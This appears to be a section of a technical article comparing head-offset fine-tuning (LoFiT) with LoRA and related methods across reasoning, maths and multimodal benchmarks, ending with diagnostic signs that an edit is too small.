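A fine-tuned model can pass all of those checks because its edit did too little. Adding heads helps if the edit has too few parameters for the task. If the task needs a change that a constant offset can't express, the user needs a different kind of edit. If the original model lacks the skill or knowledge, a larger edit may not help either.

### Where LoFiT fell short

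Besides their three main benchmarks, Yin and colleagues tested on four datasets that researchers commonly use for LoRA: SIQA, ARC-Challenge (school science questions), BoolQ and SVAMP (short maths word problems). They trained on 100 examples for each question-answering set and 350 for SVAMP, and gave offsets to about 10% of the heads.

| Model | Method | SIQA | ARC-Challenge | BoolQ | SVAMP | Average |
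|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | Untrained | 48.3 | 45.9 | 77.4 | 36.7 | 52.1 |
| | LoFiT | 59.3 | 50.3 | 80.9 | 52.3 | 60.7 |
| | LoRA | 59.8 | 50.6 | 80.8 | 56.7 | 62.0 |
| | RED | 60.4 | 51.5 | 82.2 | 55.3 | 62.4 |
| | RED, half the layers | 55.5 | 49.7 | 77.6 | 52.7 | 58.9 |
| | ReFT | 58.1 | 51.0 | 80.1 | 52.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2-13B | Untrained | 50.3 | 49.4 | 81.7 | 46.7 | 57.0 |
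| | LoFiT | 63.4 | 65.4 | 85.4 | 62.3 | 69.1 |
| | LoRA | 66.4 | 67.6 | 84.1 | 63.7 | 70.4 |
| | RED | 65.3 | 64.2 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 68.7 |
| | RED, half the layers | 59.1 | 65.5 | 82.3 | 60.7 | 66.9 |
| | ReFT | 62.5 | 64.1 | 84.3 | 60.7 | 67.9 |

LoFiT trailed LoRA by an average of 1.3 points on both models, achieving 87% of LoRA's gain on Llama 2-7B and 90% on the 13B model. The biggest shortfall was on SVAMP with the 7B model, where LoFiT scored 52.3 and LoRA 56.7. SVAMP has only 300 questions, so the gap is 13 questions. By McNemar's test, it would be significant only if fewer than about 44 questions were answered correctly by just one of the two methods, and nobody has published that number. On the 13B model, the SVAMP gap is four questions. The 3.0-point gap on SIQA with the 13B model is more convincing because that test has 1,954 questions.

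The results fit poorly with Yin and colleagues' explanation that such tasks rely on memorised knowledge and so benefit more from extra parameters than from well-chosen heads. The largest gap is on arithmetic word problems, which need little knowledge of the world. On ARC-Challenge, which needs a lot, LoFiT and LoRA are only 0.3 points apart on the smaller model.

The half-size RED baseline's results are also hard to explain by the number of parameters. Its edit is at least ten times the size of LoFiT's, yet it scored on average 1.8 points lower on the 7B model and 2.2 lower on the 13B model. On BoolQ with the 7B model, it gained 0.2 points over the model without fine-tuning. It edits only the second half of the layers, so it may have missed the layers where an edit would have helped most.

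### What more heads add

If a result is weak, editing more heads may help. Yin and colleagues tested LoFiT with different numbers of heads on MQuAKE and CLUTRR, averaging two runs. Accuracy rose with the number of heads up to about 10% of them, then levelled off between 10% and 20%. They think offsets at fewer heads, with under 10,000 parameters, are not expressive enough.

Their main results allow a similar comparison for all three models because they include LoFiT at about 3% and about 10% of the heads. The table averages the three models.

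| Task | 3% of heads | 10% of heads | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | 58.4 | 57.8 | −0.6 |
| MQuAKE | 73.0 | 74.6 | +1.6 |
| CLUTRR | 88.7 | 91.8 | +3.1 |

Tripling the budget helped every model on CLUTRR. On MQuAKE nearly all of the gain came from Gemma-7B, and the larger budget did not help on TruthfulQA. A budget of 10% is therefore a reasonable starting point, but how many heads are enough varies by task. Yin and colleagues did not run the sweep on SIQA, ARC-Challenge, BoolQ or SVAMP, where LoFiT was behind, so we don't know whether more heads would have closed those gaps.

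Oikarinen and colleagues tested much smaller budgets by training AHR on the phishing task with Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 heads. They adjusted the L1 penalty to vary how many heads training changed. With 100 training examples, changing one head raised accuracy by about 2 points and changing five raised it by about 4. Changing more heads generally gave higher accuracy, although with few examples the model needed some penalty to avoid overfitting.

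If accuracy levels off near LoRA's as heads are added, there is little left to gain. On CLUTRR, for example, LoFiT averages 91.8 with 10% of the heads and LoRA averages 92.1. If accuracy stops rising well below LoRA's, the user has reached the limit of what offsets can do with that data. Even offsets at every head add only one constant vector per layer to Llama 2-7B, or 131,072 parameters in all.

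### Missing knowledge or a constant edit

If every method stalls at the same level, the model probably lacks knowledge the task needs, and a larger edit is unlikely to help. On ARC-Challenge, all five trained versions of Llama 2-7B scored between 49.7 and 51.5, whether they had 12,000 trained parameters or 4 million. On the 13B model they scored between 64.1 and 67.6. Training raised the larger model's score by 15 to 18 points but the smaller model's by only 4 to 6. A hundred examples can't teach much science, so the gains probably came from knowledge the models already had.

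A constant edit should fail differently, helping on some problems and hurting on others. In SVAMP the model has to write an equation, and the right operation varies by problem, so an offset that made a minus sign more probable would help only on some of them. LoRA's edit depends on the input, so it can in principle favour subtraction for "how many are left" and addition for "how many in total". Its lead on SVAMP fits this account, but ReFT's edit also depends on the input, and it scored 52.7, about the same as LoFiT. Editing only prompt tokens may have lowered ReFT's score, as it probably did on TruthfulQA.

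LoFiT's MMLU-Pro score in the 2025 comparison doesn't help decide between these causes, because Llama did worse after training than before, and a lack of capacity can't explain that.

### Tiny edits trained by reinforcement learning

The best evidence that constant vectors can do difficult things comes from reinforcement learning on maths problems. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the original weights and trained one vector per layer, which they added to the residual stream at every token. In Llama-3.1-8B this takes 131,072 parameters, the same number as offsets at all 1,024 heads. The vectors are added at the end of each layer, whereas head offsets are added before the layer's feed-forward network, so the two are not identical. The vectors are still a good guide to what offsets could do with an unlimited head budget.

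Sinii and colleagues compared the vectors with rank-4 LoRA and full fine-tuning on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. During training, the model attempted each problem several times and earned a reward when the correct answer appeared in a box. The researchers then scored each version on 500 problems from each dataset, averaging over several attempts per problem. The table shows the results when training and test problems came from the same dataset.

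| Dataset | Model | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
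| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

Constant vectors recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning in every row, but the near-zero scores before training are misleading. Qwen2.5-1.5B could almost certainly do some arithmetic when it scored 0.6%, so a large part of its gain must come from learning to finish a solution and box the answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer test because it started at 66.0% on GSM8K, and there the vectors matched full fine-tuning exactly.

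In five of the eight rows, the vectors trailed full fine-tuning by 5 to 7 points, and LoRA cut the gap to between 1 and 3 points in all five. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the vectors fall short because they can't make as targeted a change as LoRA can. LoRA also trains more parameters, so the comparison alone doesn't show which difference narrowed the gap. Sinii and colleagues tried only a narrow range of training settings, which may also affect the gaps. They list 8,790 GSM8K training problems, but the dataset has only about 7,500 for training and 1,319 for testing. Some test problems may have been in the training data, which would favour the methods that memorise best.

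Evidence that the number of parameters matters less comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions already present in W, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the u numbers in v, which different layers can share. Because the edit changes a weight matrix, its effect varies with the input, unlike that of an offset.

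Comparing the bits of reward in training with the bits an edit can store is a poor way to rule out a small edit. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76% to 91% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters, and reached 95% with 120. Training used three passes over about 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, which gives at most 90,000 bits of reward, while 13 parameters at 16 bits each can store 208 bits. The edit did not need to store most of what the rewards contained.

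The 15-point gain on GSM8K may overstate the effect of training the 13 parameters. Elsewhere in the same paper, Morris and colleagues use a baseline of 88.2%, taken from other work, for the same model. The baselines probably differ because the prompts or scoring rules did. Against the 88.2% baseline, training the 13 parameters on harder problems raised GSM8K accuracy by only 3.6 points.

The gains are larger on harder tests. The next table gives the average over six sets of maths problems, including GSM8K and two competitions, after reinforcement learning on the hardest MATH-style problems.

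| Model | Untrained | About 200 parameters | About 400 to 500 | About 100,000 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 43.7 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

Training 196 parameters recovered 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only 29% on Qwen2.5-7B-Math. Even with 100,000 trained parameters, the Math model scored 4.5 points below full fine-tuning. The untrained and full fine-tuning scores come from the other work, and the competition sets are small, so differences of a point or two mean little.

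The required size also depends on the model family. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and training fewer than five parameters barely improved Llama. Larger Qwen models needed fewer parameters than smaller ones. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already in the model and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making its solutions longer. They also mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during its original training. Either explanation would make these results a poor guide to tasks that are new to the model.

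The kind of training matters most for anyone using LoFiT. When Morris and colleagues trained the same model on worked solutions instead of rewards, 13 parameters reached 83% and 120 reached 84%, but this supervised training worked best with at least a million. Their explanation is that supervised training pushes the model to reproduce every detail of a worked solution, including many that don't matter for the answer. A reward carries much less information, but all of it concerns whether the answer was right.

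LoFiT and JoLA train on example answers, so results from reinforcement learning don't show that they will work with a tiny budget. The difference between the two kinds of training may be smaller when the answer is a single word, as in CLUTRR, because there is little irrelevant detail to reproduce. Nobody has published a test of head offsets trained by reinforcement learning on these maths sets, but it would be worth trying on a task where a program can check the answer.

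The two studies suggest that, at least for maths, the constant edit is more likely to limit performance than the number of parameters. A few hundred parameters that change weight matrices came close to full fine-tuning on some models, while 131,072 parameters in constant vectors sometimes stayed 5 points behind. This is an inference and not a direct comparison, because the models and training settings differ.

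### Long contexts and long answers

Yin and colleagues tested LoFiT on English datasets with short contexts and short responses, using models no larger than 13 billion parameters. They warn that the useful heads and the results may differ with long contexts or long responses.

BoolQ comes closest to a long-context test because each question comes with a passage. LoFiT scored 80.9 against LoRA's 80.8 on the smaller model and 85.4 against 84.1 on the larger. But these passages are far shorter than a report or a set of contracts. Finding one sentence in a long document depends on where heads attend, and an offset can change that only in the layers after it.

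Long answers raise a different difficulty, because the model adds the same vector at every word. A push towards "cousin" or "uncle" is useful when the answer is one word, but in a 300-word explanation it would apply to every word. The maths experiments suggest that this isn't always a problem. The vectors Sinii and colleagues trained acted throughout multi-step solutions, and one near the end of the model favoured words such as "because" and "therefore", which are useful in many places. So offsets may suit long answers that need a consistent manner better than those that must change direction from paragraph to paragraph.

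### Options with more capacity

If offsets are no longer enough, a user can try other options before LoRA on every layer. One is RED, which adds scalings and had the best average on Llama 2-7B in the first table. Another is to keep selecting heads but train a LoRA at each one.

*Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2025) did this for models that take both images and text. Its method, Image-LoRA, trains a rank-8 LoRA on the value matrices of selected heads and applies it only to the image tokens. To choose the heads, it attaches a rank-1 LoRA to each one and measures how strongly the loss responds to it, using one forward and one backward pass per example. It then selects heads spread across the layers, giving priority to those whose gradients differ from one another.

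The Image-LoRA paper tests its method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has to click on the right part of a screenshot. The model has 112 sets of keys and values, each shared by several attention heads, and Image-LoRA counts each set as one head. The table shows the model's accuracy averaged over four image sizes.

| Heads with a LoRA | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 13.9 |
| 1 | 16.8 |
| 7 | 22.2 |
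| 28 chosen by the method | 27.8 |
| 28 chosen at random | 25.4 |
| All 112 | 27.2 |
| Standard LoRA (all heads, queries and values, every token) | 28.3 |

Image-LoRA's accuracy climbed steeply up to 28 heads, a quarter of the total, and then stopped rising. At that budget it trained about 630,000 parameters, compared with 2.5 million for standard LoRA. The test had 581 screenshots, so the small differences between the last few budgets could be due to chance. Randomly chosen heads again gave more than four fifths of the gain. Image-LoRA did slightly better than standard LoRA when images took up most of the input, and worse when they took up less.

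Restricting the edit to image tokens also leaves the model's behaviour on pure text unchanged, but the user can't then merge the adapter into the weights. A text-only model has no image tokens, so only the choice of heads and of the value matrix carries over. The closest evidence for text is the sycophancy study by Chen and colleagues, in which Llama 2-13B kept its correct answers more often after LoRA on selected heads than after LoRA on the whole model.

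Selecting layers is simpler. In *Aletheia*, Saket (2026) trained a LoRA only on the half of the layers with the largest gradients, measured on five batches of data. Across ten models of up to 72 billion parameters, this made training 16% to 28% faster than LoRA on every layer. Scores on general benchmarks were broadly the same, but the MMLU test used only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points.

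Saket's half-layer version had a higher loss on held-out data than the all-layer version, even when it was given extra steps to use up the time it had saved. Its loss was 0.354 against 0.309 on Qwen2.5-7B (15% higher) and 0.716 against 0.648 on Llama-3.1-8B (10% higher). The experiments also used only instruction-following data and included no comparison with randomly chosen layers. Selecting layers saves time, but someone who moved up from offsets to get better accuracy should first try LoRA on all layers.

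### Signs that the edit is too small

Checking for most of these signs requires training a LoRA on the same examples, with its learning rate tuned separately. One such comparison is usually enough to show whether a larger method is worth the extra effort.

1. **Offsets can't fit the training examples.** When Morris and colleagues trained fewer than 100 parameters on worked solutions, the model barely improved even on the training set. If LoRA fits the training examples and offsets do not, after a search that includes higher learning rates and more steps, the edit is too small or of the wrong kind. If both fit them but do badly on new questions, the problem is overfitting and a larger edit may make it worse.
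2. **Accuracy stops rising below LoRA's.** Train offsets at 3%, 10% and 20% of the heads, and then at all of them. If accuracy is still climbing at 10%, use more heads. If it has levelled off several points below LoRA, more heads won't help, and the user should move to an edit that varies with the input.
3. **Gains on one kind of question come with losses on another.** Score each type of answer separately. If accuracy on questions with the answer "yes" rises by 15 points and accuracy on those with the answer "no" falls by 12, the offsets have probably made the model say "yes" more often. LoRA's scores on the same groups will show whether an edit that depends on the input can avoid this.
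4. **LoRA's lead grows with more data.** Offsets and AHR have done best with about 100 examples or fewer. If doubling the training set helps LoRA much more than it helps the head edit, the head edit has probably reached its limit.
5. **Long replies get worse as they go on.** Compare the first and last paragraphs of a sample of replies. Repeated phrases or drift towards the vocabulary of the training answers suggest that a constant push is doing harm later in the text.

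A low score is not a reason to move to a larger method if LoRA on every layer also fails, because the original model may lack the skill. The user can test this without further training by putting solved examples in the prompt and having the original model attempt each of a few dozen questions 50 times. If it gets most of the questions wrong on every attempt, the user probably needs either much more training data than a few hundred examples or a stronger model.
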